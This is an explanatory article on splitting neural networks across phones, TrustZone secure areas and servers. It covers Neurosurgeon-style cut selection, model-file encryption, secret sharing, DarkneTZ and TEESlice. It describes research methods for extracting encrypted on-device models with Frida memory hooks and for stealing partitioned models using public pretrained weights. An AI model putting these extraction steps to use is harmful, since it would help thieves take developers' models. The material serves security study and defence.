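# Splitting machine learning models on mobile devices: attacks and protections

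## Why phones run models in pieces, and who might attack them

Model fragmentation means dividing one neural network into pieces that run in different places. On a phone, the pieces may sit on two sides of a hardware barrier inside a single chip, or the first piece may run on the phone and the rest on a server or on other people's devices. Engineers split networks mainly because the whole thing does not fit, or does not run fast enough, where they would like to put it. The side effect is that somebody gets a partial view of the model, or of the user's data, and a partial view can be enough to attack. ("Model fragmentation" has also served as a name for the proliferation of model variants inside an organisation, as in Ivezic's *Model Fragmentation Is Model Sprawl, and Nobody Has the Inventory* (2023), but here it means literal splitting.)

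### What crosses a cut

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights (the numbers set during training), and passes a new list, called its activations, to the next layer. A network can therefore be split between any two layers, as long as the first piece sends its final activations to the second.

To improve a weight during training, the software computes a gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if that weight moved slightly. The gradients for early layers depend on those for later layers, so training a split model also requires sending gradients back across the cut.

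The company that built the model cares most about the weights, which it paid to train. The user has more reason to care about the activations, which are computed from a photo or a typed question and can contain enough information for someone to reconstruct the original.

### Why the whole model does not fit

A language model with 7 billion weights at 4 bits each needs 3.5 GB of memory for the weights alone. A phone with 8 GB can hold it, though this leaves less memory for other apps. A phone with 4 GB cannot practically hold it, because only half a gigabyte would remain for the operating system and everything else. Such phones may return. *Big downgrade* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a leaker's unconfirmed report that several Android makers plan 4 GB for their budget models in 2027, as memory prices rise.

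Protected memory is even scarcer than ordinary memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the main operating system cannot read. Arm's version for phones and microcontrollers is TrustZone, which divides the chip into a normal world, where Android and the apps run, and a secure world with its own small operating system. A memory controller divides addresses into secure and non-secure ranges. It blocks the normal world from accessing the secure ones, as *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* (2024) describes. Normal code can call into the secure world only at fixed entry points, so it cannot jump into the middle of a secure routine. Designers keep the secure world small because any bug inside it could expose the whole area to attackers.

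According to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), the secure world on microcontrollers in practice holds a small core of security-critical components, such as the code that checks the software at start-up and the store for secret keys. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) reports that TrustZone's secure memory is at most 3 to 5 MB. The 3.5 GB model is 700 times the size of even the upper limit.

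A phone maker could reserve more protected memory, but that would leave less for the rest of the phone. *Tessera* (2026) points out that reserving 2 GB on an 8 GB phone leaves 6 GB for normal use, and that most of the reserved memory sits idle because inference uses only a small tile of the model at a time. Reserving memory only when it is needed is also difficult. According to *FlexServe* (2026), TrustZone can mark only a limited number of regions as secure (eight, for example), and each must be a contiguous block of physical memory, so the system must first merge scattered free pages, which is slow.

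Another reason to split a model is that vendors of proprietary language models are reluctant to ship a complete copy to anyone's phone, even when it would fit in memory, as Fan and Wang (2026) point out in *What Does the Server See?*. Keeping most of the layers on a server lets them avoid doing so.

### Ways of cutting a network

The simplest way to split a model is by depth, running the first layers in one place and the rest in another. Anyone can split a trained model this way without retraining it, and the output stays the same because only the location of the arithmetic changes. However, each piece has to wait for the previous one to finish. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Partition* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) reviews 60 papers on running networks across phones, nearby servers and the cloud. Most of the papers it classifies split models between layers, while only four split within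 a layer and three divide the input data instead.

A network can also be split into parallel branches, which *SplitPlace* (Tuli, Casale and Jennings, 2022) calls semantic splitting. The designer groups the weights by the features they use and removes the connections between groups, so that the branches run at the same time on different machines and each produces part of the result. This is faster, but the branches share little information, which lowers accuracy, and an off-the-shelf model has to be retrained to work this way. On ten edge machines running image classifiers, splitting by depth was more accurate but slower than splitting into branches. The SplitPlace scheduler chooses between the two methods for each task, according to its deadline.

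A designer can also split a model by type of operation. Most of the work in a network is multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics chips and neural processors do well. The non-linear steps in between take little computation, so the designer can run the multiplications on the fast chip and keep the other steps somewhere safer. But the fast chip then holds the weights unprotected, unless the designer first disguises them with a secret transformation (weight obfuscation).

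A network can also be split between secure and normal hardware, with part of it running inside TrustZone and the rest outside. The boundary can follow depth, branches or operation type, so this is not really a separate way of dividing the network. Unusually, both sides are on the same phone and so have the same owner.

### Choosing the cut

The idea of calculating the best place to cut goes back to Kang, Hauswald and colleagues (2017), in *Neurosurgeon*. They started from three costs: the time the phone needs for the layers before the cut, the time to upload the activations, and the time the server needs for the remaining layers. For a cut after layer *j* the total is

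$$T(j) = \sum_{i \le j} t^{\text{phone}}_i + \frac{D_j}{B} + \sum_{k > j} t^{\text{server}}_k$$

where $D_j$ is the size of layer *j*'s output and $B$ is the upload speed. The Neurosurgeon software estimates each layer's time from its type and dimensions, using measurements that it makes once per device, and picks the *j* with the smallest total.

One test ran AlexNet, an image classifier, on a 152-kilobyte picture. A Jetson TK1, a development board with 2 GB of memory and a mobile graphics chip, stood in for the phone, and the server had an Nvidia Tesla K40. Uploading the picture over Wi-Fi took 95 milliseconds, and processing it on the server took another 6. Running the whole model on the board took 81 milliseconds. The fastest option was to run the model on the board through the last pooling layer and the rest on the server, which took half as long as using the server alone.

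| Cut | Phone (ms) | Transfer (ms) | Server (ms) | Total (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer (all on the server) | 0 | 95 | 6 | 101 |
| After the last pooling layer | about 21–27 | about 24 | under 6 | about 50 |
| After the last layer (all on the phone) | 81 | 0 | 0 | 81 |

The breakdown in the middle row is an estimate. It combines the twofold speed-up with a measurement in *LENS* (2021), where the data entering AlexNet's first fully connected layer was about a quarter the size of the original input.

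Cutting AlexNet in the middle works best because of the order of its layers. The early convolution layers slide hundreds of small filters over the picture, which increases the amount of data. Pooling layers then summarise neighbouring values and shrink the data by up to 4.7 times. The fully connected layers, where every input feeds every output, come last and are slow on the phone; the first of them accounts for 45% of the running time. The best cut is therefore between the last pooling layer and the first fully connected layer. Any earlier cut is pointless because the activations are bigger than the picture itself until that last pooling layer.

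The best place to cut a neural network also depends on the connection and the device's hardware. Over 3G, the upload alone took 870 milliseconds, so it was best to run the whole network on the phone. When AlexNet ran on the board's ordinary processor instead of its graphics chip, it took 382 milliseconds, and over Wi-Fi it was better to run the whole network off the device. *Autodidactic Neurosurgeon* (2021) found a similar pattern with VGG16, another image classifier, where the best cut tended to move later in the network as the upload rate fell from 50 to 16 to 4 megabits per second.

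Kang and colleagues found that their speech and text networks had no layers that expand or shrink the data, so the best cut was always at one end or the other. Modern language models behave in much the same way. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a system built around the 7-billion-weight model Mistral 7B. Each token (a word or word fragment) crosses the cut as 4,096 two-byte numbers, about 8 kilobytes, and no later pooling layer shrinks the data. The round trip is a bigger problem than the amount of data. The model produces one token at a time, and each token has to go to the server and back, so a network delay of around 80 milliseconds limits plain decoding to roughly 8 to 11 tokens per second. The local machine in this system used a desktop graphics card, an RTX 3090, and was not a phone. Moving the cut deeper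 does not reduce the data sent, so privacy is one of the better reasons for choosing one position over another.

Neurosurgeon's formula accounts for how many bytes cross the cut, but it has no term for privacy, so it doesn't measure what someone could learn from those bytes.

### Two opposite attackers

When all the pieces stay inside one phone, the natural attacker is the phone's owner, or malicious software that has taken over the operating system, and the target is the model. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI that runs on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider this threat realistic because the developer ships the model to the attacker. Somebody who installs the app on their own phone can search its files, attach debugging tools and dump its memory at leisure, and needs no victim present. Reading another person's phone while it runs is harder, and so is getting past hardware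 isolation, which TrustZone provides.

When pieces run on different machines, the attacker is instead the server's operator, or another participant whose device runs some of the layers, and the target is the user's data. Researchers usually assume an honest-but-curious attacker, which follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. In Fan and Wang's version, the server has all the weights, including those of the layers on the user's device, and sees the activations it receives, but it is not allowed to tamper with the answers. This attacker is fairly passive, and [later experiments on prompt recovery] show how much it can learn.

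A defence against one of these attackers may do nothing against the other, or may even help the other. If a vendor keeps nearly all the layers on its server, the phone's owner has little to steal, but the server receives activations from very early in the network, which are close to what the user typed.

In model stealing, the attacker builds a surrogate, a copy that behaves like the protected model, with or without recovering the exact weights. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data, which could reveal a diagnosis if, say, all the training records came from patients with one disease. Input reconstruction recovers the user's image or text from activations or gradients. ("Model inversion" usually refers to reconstructing training examples, though usage varies.) Input reconstruction can work even on activations from deep in the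 model. One attack in the review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, produced recognisable pictures from activations that had passed through as many as 42 convolution layers. Tampering changes the model itself, for instance by adding a hidden branch that gives a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears.

Hiding the entire model would not stop all of this, because an attacker can still send inputs, collect the outputs and train a surrogate on the pairs. Concealment alone cannot reduce an attacker's success below this black-box baseline, so a split model should be judged by how much its exposed pieces help an attacker beyond it. They can help a lot. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe REOM, a tool that converted 92.6% of 244 models from real apps into a form that lets an attacker compute gradients. Attacks that used those gradients to craft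 misleading inputs succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box methods.

### Where the research has gone

Tsiatsikas and colleagues published their systematic review in May 2026. They searched the Scopus database for peer-reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and kept 17 attack papers and 44 defence papers. The two groups do not match. Twenty-seven of the defences protect the model as intellectual property, the main subject of only four of the attacks. The attackers' favourite topic, with six papers, was adversarial inputs, meaning data that someone has doctored to make a model err, and no defence paper dealt with those. None dealt with attacks on availability either, such as draining the battery. Fifteen of the defences work by splitting the model, and only five concern language models, all from 2024 or later. (The review's own summaries wobble: 27 of 44 is 61%, which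 becomes "half" in the abstract and "around two thirds" in the conclusion, and the introduction counts 71 papers where the selection table has 61.)

Seventeen attack papers is not many, and the search may have widened the gap between attack and defence papers. The query for attacks included the word "adversarial" but the query for defences did not, so the search could miss a paper on protecting phone models against manipulated inputs if its abstract didn't mention defence. The review also leaves out distributed training, which excludes much of the threat from servers and other participants.

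A July 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues examined how practical the attacks are and found that many need a good deal of luck. To feed a doctored image to someone else's phone, an attacker has to get between the user and the camera, or persuade the user to install a modified app. The defences they found are partial and centre on protecting the model. Their taxonomy lists every class of defence as mitigating model stealing, but none as mitigating attacks on energy use and speed.

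The two surveys differ over adversarial inputs, but the difference seems to be only in how they classify defenses. Huang and colleagues say that tools such as ModelObfuscator, which scrambles a model's structure and weights, make such inputs harder to craft, while Tsiatsikas and colleagues classify the same tool as protection against reverse engineering. Huang and colleagues' point about practicality may also help explain why so much work has gone into preventing theft, since a thief needs only a copy of the app and some time.

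## Encrypting model files and scattering the pieces

The easiest way to slow such a thief down is to encrypt the model file before shipping it. Developers usually do this with AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), a cipher that encrypts and decrypts data with the same secret key. Anyone who copies the file without the key gets what looks like random noise. Decryption is fast for small models. In *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) timed an AES package on a Pixel 6 phone and found that it decrypted a 1 MB file in 0.02 seconds.

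A processor can't multiply by a weight it can't read, so the app must eventually decrypt the weights on the attacker's own phone.

### The life of an encrypted model file

1. The developer exports the trained model and encrypts it. At this point the only plaintext (unencrypted) copy is on the developer's own machines.
2. The encrypted file travels to the phone, inside the app package or as a separate download after installation.
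3. The app obtains the key. The key may sit somewhere in the app's code, a server may send it, or a software library from the model's vendor may release it after checking a licence.
4. The app decrypts the file into a block of memory. This is the first plaintext on the phone.
5. The machine learning framework reads that block and builds the network from it, sometimes making further copies of the weights, for instance for the graphics chip.
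6. The model runs, and the weights stay readable for as long as it is loaded.
7. The app gives the memory back. Unless the programmer wiped it first, the weights remain there until something overwrites them.

Step 3 can fail before the app runs. If the key is in the app package, someone who searches the package patiently can find it. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, also found developers shipping their licence files unprotected, so a thief could copy the licence and use the vendor's own library to decrypt the model. They counted 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one licence used by 12 companies. The vendor Face++ was charging $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence at the time, which suggests a motive for copying.

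Platform makers have improved step 3 but left step 4 unchanged. According to Apple's developer documentation, a model can be encrypted when the app is built, and the phone requests the key from Apple's servers the first time it loads the model. This keeps the key out of the app package, but Core ML, Apple's framework for running models on its devices, still decrypts the model into memory. Samsung's Knox also uses AES, and according to Nayan and colleagues, the decrypted model then works like any plaintext model.

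### How many apps encrypt, and how well it holds

The study by Sun and colleagues is old now, but later teams still build on its methods. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, and found 1,468 with models on board. To tell encrypted files from plain ones they measured each file's entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{b=0}^{255} p_b \log_2 p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the fraction of the file's bytes that have the value $b$. In well-encrypted data all 256 values are about equally common, which makes $H$ almost exactly 8. Plain model files typically came out between 3.5 and 7.5, and the team set the bar for encryption at 7.99, after ruling out compressed files, which also score high.

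By that test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) left their models unprotected. Of the 6,522 model files, 4,254 (65%, though the paper prints 77%) were unprotected. Among apps with models, only 26% of those on Google Play protected them, compared with 66% of those on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant. Part of the gap probably comes from the libraries developers used. More than 79% of apps using SenseTime's framework had encrypted models, compared with about 20% of those using TensorFlow, and SenseTime developers could get encryption from a ready-made library.

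The team then attacked the encrypted models as a phone's owner would, by running the apps on their own devices with Frida, a tool that injects code into a running program. By default, they waited for step 7. Whenever the app was about to free a large block of memory, the injected code copied it, and the researchers searched the copy for layer names or other signs of a model format. If they found none, they looked for a block exactly as big as the encrypted file. Waiting for step 7 was enough for 12 of the 15 models they describe individually. The researchers also recovered the plaintext from a loan app that encrypted each of its models, bundled them together and encrypted the bundle again.

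The researchers tried 82 apps, triggered the machine learning feature in 29, and recovered models from 18 of those. That is a success rate of 62% (the paper prints 66%), counting only the apps they could get to run properly. Some of the others required a local bank account or a phone number from the right region. Because many apps license the same models from the same vendors, the 18 successes exposed the models in 347 apps.

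Later teams have repeated parts of the exercise:

| Study | Sample | Models in plaintext | Encrypted models recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 Android apps with models | 65% of files | 18 of 29 (by app) |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 210,000 Android app packages | 49% of all models, 34% of distinct ones | 0 of 10 |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS* | 403 Google Play apps with models | 1,345 of 1,366 | 19 of 21 |

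Each team counted something different, so these figures don't form a trend. The third row covers only TFLite, Google's model format for phones, and the team found files by their usual TFLite names. They would have missed an encrypted model with an unusual name, so the true share of encrypted models is probably higher than the 1.5% in their sample.

The figures in the last column need even more careful reading. Nayan and colleagues recovered no complete model out of ten, partly because some apps blocked injected code and some required foreign phone numbers, so their zero mostly reflects how much manual work the attack takes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues recovered a third of their encrypted models with the older method, which often returned models without the input and output descriptions needed to use them. They raised this to 90% by also tracing the calls each app made while its model ran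 and using the data passed in those calls to fill in the missing descriptions.

An attacker may not need to understand the model file, because reusing the app's own loading code also reuses its decryption. *DeMistify* (2024) describes a tool that finds and reuses the parts of an app that load and call its model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that it worked on 1,250 of 1,511 apps (83%).

In their 2026 survey, Huang, Zheng and colleagues still count customised encryption as a serious obstacle to extraction. That seems right for attackers trying to extract thousands of models automatically. But the evidence suggests it is not a serious obstacle for an attacker who can spend a few hours on one valuable model, since Sun and colleagues allowed themselves two hours per app.

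The newest measurement, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, November 2026), covers the models that Apple ships inside its own operating systems. The team gathered 1,137 Core ML files from system images, an iPhone X and a jailbroken virtual iPhone. At least 368 contained weights in plaintext, and the team recognised no encryption in any of the formats that held weights. The evidence is thin for 43 of the 281 blocks of weights that they classed as plain decimal numbers, which passed only because every sampled value was identical. A stricter test leaves 238. The team also converted 155 compiled models into a form that runs in Apple's ordinary developer tools. Apple offers model encryption to app developers but doesn't seem to use it for these models, which do things like filter text messages and predict battery charging.

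### Fragmenting, encrypting and dispersing

Ordinary encryption relies on one key to protect all the data. *Data Protection: Combining Fragmentation, Encryption, and Dispersion* (2015), by Memmi, Kapusta and Qiu, describes an alternative, which is to cut data into fragments, protect each fragment according to how much it reveals, and store the fragments in different places, so that breaking into one place isn't enough to recover the data. The paper was written with files and cloud storage in mind, not neural networks.

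The lightest version encrypts only the most informative fragment. In a photograph, a mathematical transform can separate the broad shapes from the fine detail. The broad shapes take up little space but carry most of what a viewer recognises, so the owner encrypts them, keeps them on a trusted device and puts the rest in cheap storage. A snooping storage provider then can't see the picture clearly, but may still make out edges and textures.

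It is less obvious which fragment matters in a neural network. Withholding a very small one can be enough to break the model. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe NNSplitter, a defence that keeps 0.002% of the weights in trusted hardware. Without them, the exposed remainder is only 10% accurate, but that is its accuracy before any retraining. A thief with some training data could try to retrain it, and the other 99.998% of the weights might be a very good starting point.

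An all-or-nothing transform avoids having to choose, because it makes every fragment essential. Rivest introduced the idea in 1997. In a simplified form, the software picks a random key $K$ and turns the data blocks $m_1, \dots, m_s$ into

$$c_i = m_i \oplus E_K(i), \qquad c_{s+1} = K \oplus h(c_1, \dots, c_s)$$

Here $E_K(i)$ is the number $i$ encrypted with $K$, $h$ is a public hash function (a fixed procedure that condenses any data into a short, unpredictable string), and $\oplus$ combines two strings of bits so that combining the result with either string gives back the other. Someone with all the blocks computes the hash, uses it to recover $K$ from the last block, and decrypts the rest. This fails if even one block is missing, because the hash requires all of the first $s$ blocks and the last block contains the masked $K$.

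The transform has no lasting secret, so it does not protect against a thief who has the complete file. It helps when the blocks are stored in different places, or when the owner encrypts one of them with a separate key. Encrypting just that block protects the whole file, which reduces computation on a slow device.

Secret sharing goes further, and the simplest version needs only addition. Suppose one weight, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, is 87. The software draws a random number from the same range, say 200, and makes that share A. Share B is 87 − 200 = −113, which becomes 143 if the numbers wrap round at 256. Adding the shares gives 200 + 143 = 343, and subtracting 256 recovers the weight, 87.

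A thief who has only share B knows 143. The weight could still be 87, if share A is 200, or 12, if share A is 125. Every possible weight matches exactly one value of share A, and all those values were equally likely, so the thief learns nothing about the weight from 143. No amount of computing power changes this, whereas a thief could in principle break AES by trying every key.

The software has to generate a new random number for every weight. If it used 200 again for a second weight of 90, that weight's share B would be 146, and the thief could see that the two weights differ by 3. Because every weight needs its own random number, each share is as big as the model. A 3.5 GB language model becomes two 3.5 GB files, and the model can't be recovered if either one is lost.

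Shamir's 1979 scheme deals with the second problem by letting, for example, any two of three shares recover the secret. It places the secret on a random straight line and hands out other points on that line as shares, since two points are enough to redraw it. If the secret is 87, at position 0, and the line has a slope of 50, the shares at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 137, 187 and 237. A real system uses wrap-around arithmetic so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret. Krawczyk's 1993 scheme makes the shares smaller by encrypting the file, cutting up the encrypted version, and secret-sharing only the key. Two holders would then store about 1.75 GB each plus a few bytes of key share, but the protection is again only as strong as the cipher.

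### What scattering can do on a phone

All this works well for data at rest or in transit when an attacker can reach only one of the places, as with a dishonest cloud provider, someone who steals a backup, or an eavesdropper on one of two connections. It doesn't work against the phone's owner. If both shares are on the phone, the owner has both. If one is on a server, the phone has to fetch it before the model can run, and the app then adds the shares together in ordinary memory. That brings us back to step 4, and the owner can still use Frida at step 7.

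The shares can stay apart for part of the computation. In a linear layer, two machines can each multiply one share of the weights by the same input, and adding their results gives the right answer, so neither machine needs to hold the actual weights. This doesn't work for non-linear steps, such as the common one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the true value is 5 and the shares (without wrapping, for simplicity) are −3 and 8, the two machines produce 0 and 8, which add up to 8 instead of 5. Computing these steps correctly while keeping the shares apart takes extra messages between the machines or other cryptography for computing on hidden data, which is much slower.

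Nobody appears to have published a test of dispersing a neural network's weights on a phone, by secret sharing or by an all-or-nothing transform. The 2026 survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues includes neither method among its defences, though this is only weak evidence that no test exists. The closest defences it covers are NNSplitter and T-Slices, which both need an area of the phone that its owner cannot read. T-Slices keeps the idle parts of a model encrypted in ordinary memory and decrypts each part only inside TrustZone.

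## Putting part of a network in a phone's secure area

TrustZone gives a phone a small area that the phone's owner cannot read. *AttestLLM* (2025) puts its memory at 10 to 32 MB. This is more than the 3 to 5 MB quoted earlier, but still too little for ResNet-50, a mid-sized image classifier that takes up 87 MB. Designers have therefore tried putting part of a network in the secure world and leaving the rest outside, where it can also use the graphics chip, but it is difficult to choose which part to put inside.

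### Hiding the last layers

In *DarkneTZ*, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) put the last layers in the secure area to try to stop membership inference. Earlier research had suggested that these layers leak membership information. Early layers learn general features useful for almost any task, such as the colours in a picture. Later layers learn what is specific to the job, such as whose face is whose, so they depend more on the particular training examples. An earlier attack that could read every layer had also got the most membership information from the output, which makes sense because a network tends to be more confident about examples it saw in training. One of the networks tested in *DarkneTZ* classified 97.0% of its training pictures correctly but only 43.9% of new ones, a large gap that an attacker can exploit.

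In DarkneTZ, an ordinary app runs the early layers in the normal world and copies their activations into a buffer that both worlds can access. A trusted app in the secure world decrypts the last layers with a key from secure storage, reads the activations, finishes the calculation and returns the result. It can trim the result first, for example to the most likely class and its score. The attacker controls everything in the normal world.

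Mo and colleagues tested this on a HiKey 960, a development board with a phone-class processor, 4 GB of ordinary memory and 16 MB of secure memory. The secure memory could hold at least the last layer of the networks they tried. An output layer for 1,000 classes can take 4 MB. They measured the attack's precision, the share of records it labelled as training data that really were training data. On AlexNet, trained to sort small pictures into 100 classes, precision was 84.7% with every layer exposed and 51.1% with the last layer hidden, which is close to guessing. On a much deeper network, precision fell from 88.3% to 50.6%. Hiding the first layers instead made little difference.

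Hiding the last layer added about 3% to processor time. The abstract also gives an overhead of up to 10% for training with the whole secure area full. But a single inference with the area full took up to ten times the processor time, apparently because the board had to start the trusted app and set up its memory from scratch.

This seemed a very good trade-off, since it stopped a whole class of attack with only 3% overhead. But the attacker in these experiments only studied the exposed layers as they were. Mo and colleagues did not test model stealing, in which a more ambitious attacker would try to replace the missing layer and recover the whole model.

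### Five families of partition

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, reviewed 15 designs published between 2018 and 2023 that split a network between a TEE and a graphics chip. They set aside five, mostly because those could not prevent model stealing. They sorted the other ten into five families and attacked one system from each.

- **Deep layers.** This is DarkneTZ's approach, with the last layer in the TEE.
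- **Shallow layers.** A system called Serdab keeps the first four layers in the TEE. Early activations resemble the input, so this is a natural way to protect a user's picture from a cloud provider, and at least one earlier design in this family did exactly that. It is less obvious why it should stop a thief who owns the phone and already has the picture.
- **Large weights.** A system the paper calls Magnitude protects the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, along with the non-linear steps. Those weights presumably have the most influence on the output.
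- **Intermediate layers.** SOTER picks 20% of the layers at random. It multiplies the remaining layers by a number to conceal their true values.
- **Non-linear layers, with disguised linear ones.** ShadowNet keeps the non-linear steps in the TEE and runs the convolution layers on the graphics chip, after adding random masks to their weights and shuffling the filters.

The designers of all five systems assumed that the part of the network left outside the secure area would be of little use to an attacker. They each tested this assumption, but against attackers who started with almost nothing.

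### An attacker with a public model

Phone developers seldom train a network from nothing. They download a pretrained model, which somebody else has already trained on a large public dataset, and continue training it on their own data. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a thief can download the same public model. Their attack goes like this:

1. The attacker works out the protected network's architecture from the exposed pieces and the outputs, and downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
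2. The attacker copies the exposed weights into the matching places in the public model. The hidden places keep their public weights for now. (ShadowNet's weights need an extra step to undo the disguise, and the team recovered about 95% of them.)
3. The attacker sends inputs to the protected model, records the label that comes back for each, and trains the patched-up surrogate on these pairs. The number of queries stays below 1% of the size of the training set. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 training pictures, so the attacker gets fewer than 500 queries.
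4. For membership inference, the attacker trains a second, simpler classifier on the surrogate's confidence scores, and uses it to guess whether the original model had a given record in its training data.

The black-box attacker skips step 2 and follows the other steps, starting from the unmodified public model. The comparison is well designed because any difference between the two attackers comes from the exposed pieces. It can also be run without a phone, since the result depends only on which weights the attacker can see.

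The main results cover three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16), each tested on four image datasets. According to the paper's introduction, the stolen models were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 4.24 times without protection. Membership inference was 1.16 to 1.28 times as accurate as the baseline, compared with 1.36 times without protection.

Those ranges leave out Serdab and ShadowNet, which did worse. In the full results below, the last two columns show how much of the network's arithmetic would have to move into the TEE before an attacker did no better than the black-box one.

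| System | In the TEE | Stealing | Membership | TEE share needed against stealing | TEE share needed against membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92× | 1.28× | 82% | 17% |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03× | 1.34× | 95% | 68% |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 3.91× | 1.25× | 91% | 56% |
| SOTER | Random 20% of layers | 3.76× | 1.16× | 95% | 42% |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear steps | 4.28× | 1.39× | – | – |
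| No protection | Nothing | 4.28× | 1.39× | – | – |

(The paper gives the figure for no protection as 4.24, 4.26 and 4.28 in different places. ShadowNet's 4.28 looks like a slip, because its 12 individual results average 3.98. Neither changes the conclusion.)

The multiples are a little hard to interpret because they depend on how badly the black-box attacker does. One of the image datasets has only four classes, and its baseline is already above 45%, so even a perfect copy can only about double it. The raw percentages are clearer. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the black-box attacker's copy was right 19.9% of the time, the copy made from DarkneTZ's exposed layers 87.6%, and the unprotected model 95.9%. The exposed layers therefore gave the attacker 89% of the accuracy gain that hiding the whole model would have prevented. For membership inference the baseline is 50%, so the multiples in the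 table correspond to attacks that are right 58% to 70% of the time.

The same group later repeated the work with more experiments. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports slightly worse results for the defences. The figure for stealing was 3.85 to 4.56 times the baseline with the defences, compared with 4.57 times with no protection.

DarkneTZ does better in the right-hand columns than in the rest of the table. Stopping membership inference by moving the last layers into the TEE takes about 17% of the arithmetic, far less than the other families need. Mo and colleagues seem to have been right about where most of the membership information is, but protecting one layer isn't enough to keep it from leaking when the attacker can build a surrogate. Preventing model stealing requires putting an average of 82% of the arithmetic in the TEE, which leaves little reason to split the network.

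The amount of computation that needs protection also varies widely around these averages. For AlexNet, moving 39% of the arithmetic into the TEE, starting from the output end, was enough on two of the image datasets, but the other two required moving 100%. Zhang and colleagues could not find a rule that predicts the right amount, so a developer using one of these methods would have to attack their own model at many settings to find it.

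### Why the cut comes too late

Zhang and colleagues blame the order of the work. In all five families the developer trains the complete network on private data and cuts it up afterwards. A training step changes each weight $w$ according to

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the model's error on the private examples and $\eta$ is a small constant. Every weight has its own gradient, so every layer moves by an amount that depends on the private data. After thousands of such steps there is no private part of the network to lock away. Some of the private information is everywhere.

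The hidden part is also often easy for a thief to rebuild. The last layer of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. DarkneTZ hides those 5,000 and exposes the rest, which have already adapted to the task. A few hundred labelled pictures are too few to train 11 million weights well, but probably enough to train 5,000 reasonably well.

### TEESlice trains the secret part separately

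In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called TEESlice. It is based on the idea that if training on private data contaminates every weight it touches, the exposed weights should never be trained on that data. TEESlice works in four stages.

The **backbone** is a public pretrained model that the developer freezes. Anyone can already download its weights, so exposing them reveals nothing new. The experiments use ResNet18 as the backbone, even when the model to protect is an AlexNet or a VGG16.

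The developer adds small extra layers, called slices, to the backbone. Each slice transforms the output of one backbone layer and feeds the result into a nearby later layer, and is 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds. Only the slices learn from the private data. The same training also adjusts each slice's importance score, a number that multiplies the slice's output. A slice whose score ends up near zero contributes almost nothing.

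**Pruning.** This first version has too many slices for a TEE. The software removes those with very low scores, then checks the model's accuracy. If it is within 1% of an ordinary trained model's, the software removes a few more of the least important slices and retrains the rest. Otherwise it continues training without removing any. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the last version that passed the check. Nobody has to measure security during pruning, because pruning affects only speed and accuracy.

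After deployment, the device runs the slices and the non-linear steps in the TEE and the backbone's multiplications on the graphics chip. The activations that pass between the two need protection, because an attacker who could see each slice's inputs and outputs could train a copy of that slice.

TEESlice hides the activations with a one-time pad, a random number that it adds to each value and uses only once. This works because multiplying by the backbone's weights is a linear operation, like the one that let two machines work on separate shares of a secret in the previous section. If $h$ is the activation, $r$ the pad, $p$ a prime number at which the arithmetic wraps round, and $g$ the backbone layer, the TEE sends out

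$$h_e = (h + r) \bmod p$$

and recovers the answer from

$$g(h) = g(h_e) - g(r) \pmod p$$

Suppose the activation is 5, the pad is 90, the layer multiplies by 3 and numbers wrap at 257. The TEE adds the pad to the activation and sends 95 to the graphics chip. The chip computes 285, which wraps to 28. The TEE already has the layer's answer for the pad, which is 270, or 13 after wrapping. It subtracts 13 from 28 and gets 15, the correct result for 5. The graphics chip handled only 95 and 28, and with a different pad those numbers could have come from any activation.

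Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice against their own attack. Membership inference did no better than guessing, but stealing accuracy averaged 1.23 times the black-box baseline, slightly above the black-box level that the paper claims. In the worst case, VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the stolen copy reached 30.9% accuracy against a baseline of 14.6%, still far below the 87.8% that the same attack achieved against DarkneTZ. In four of the 12 cases the stolen copy fell below the baseline, so some of the excess may be noise. In a further test, the team gave the attacker up to 30,000 queries and found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and hiding the whole model.

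### What TEESlice costs and assumes

The TEE does on average 5% of the arithmetic, compared with the 82% or more that the older families need to stop model stealing. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.34% in relative terms, leaving out AlexNet, which improved because the backbone was a better network than the original. The largest drop was for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a version of the collection with 100 classes, from 79.9% to 76.8%, which is more than the 1% that the pruning is supposed to allow.

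The speed tests ran on a desktop PC, not a phone. The PC had an Intel Core i7-8700 processor with SGX, Intel's version of a TEE, and an Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card.

| Set-up | Images per second |
|---|---|
| Whole model in the TEE | 1.6–7.7 |
| TEESlice | 41–86 |
| No protection | 103–495 |

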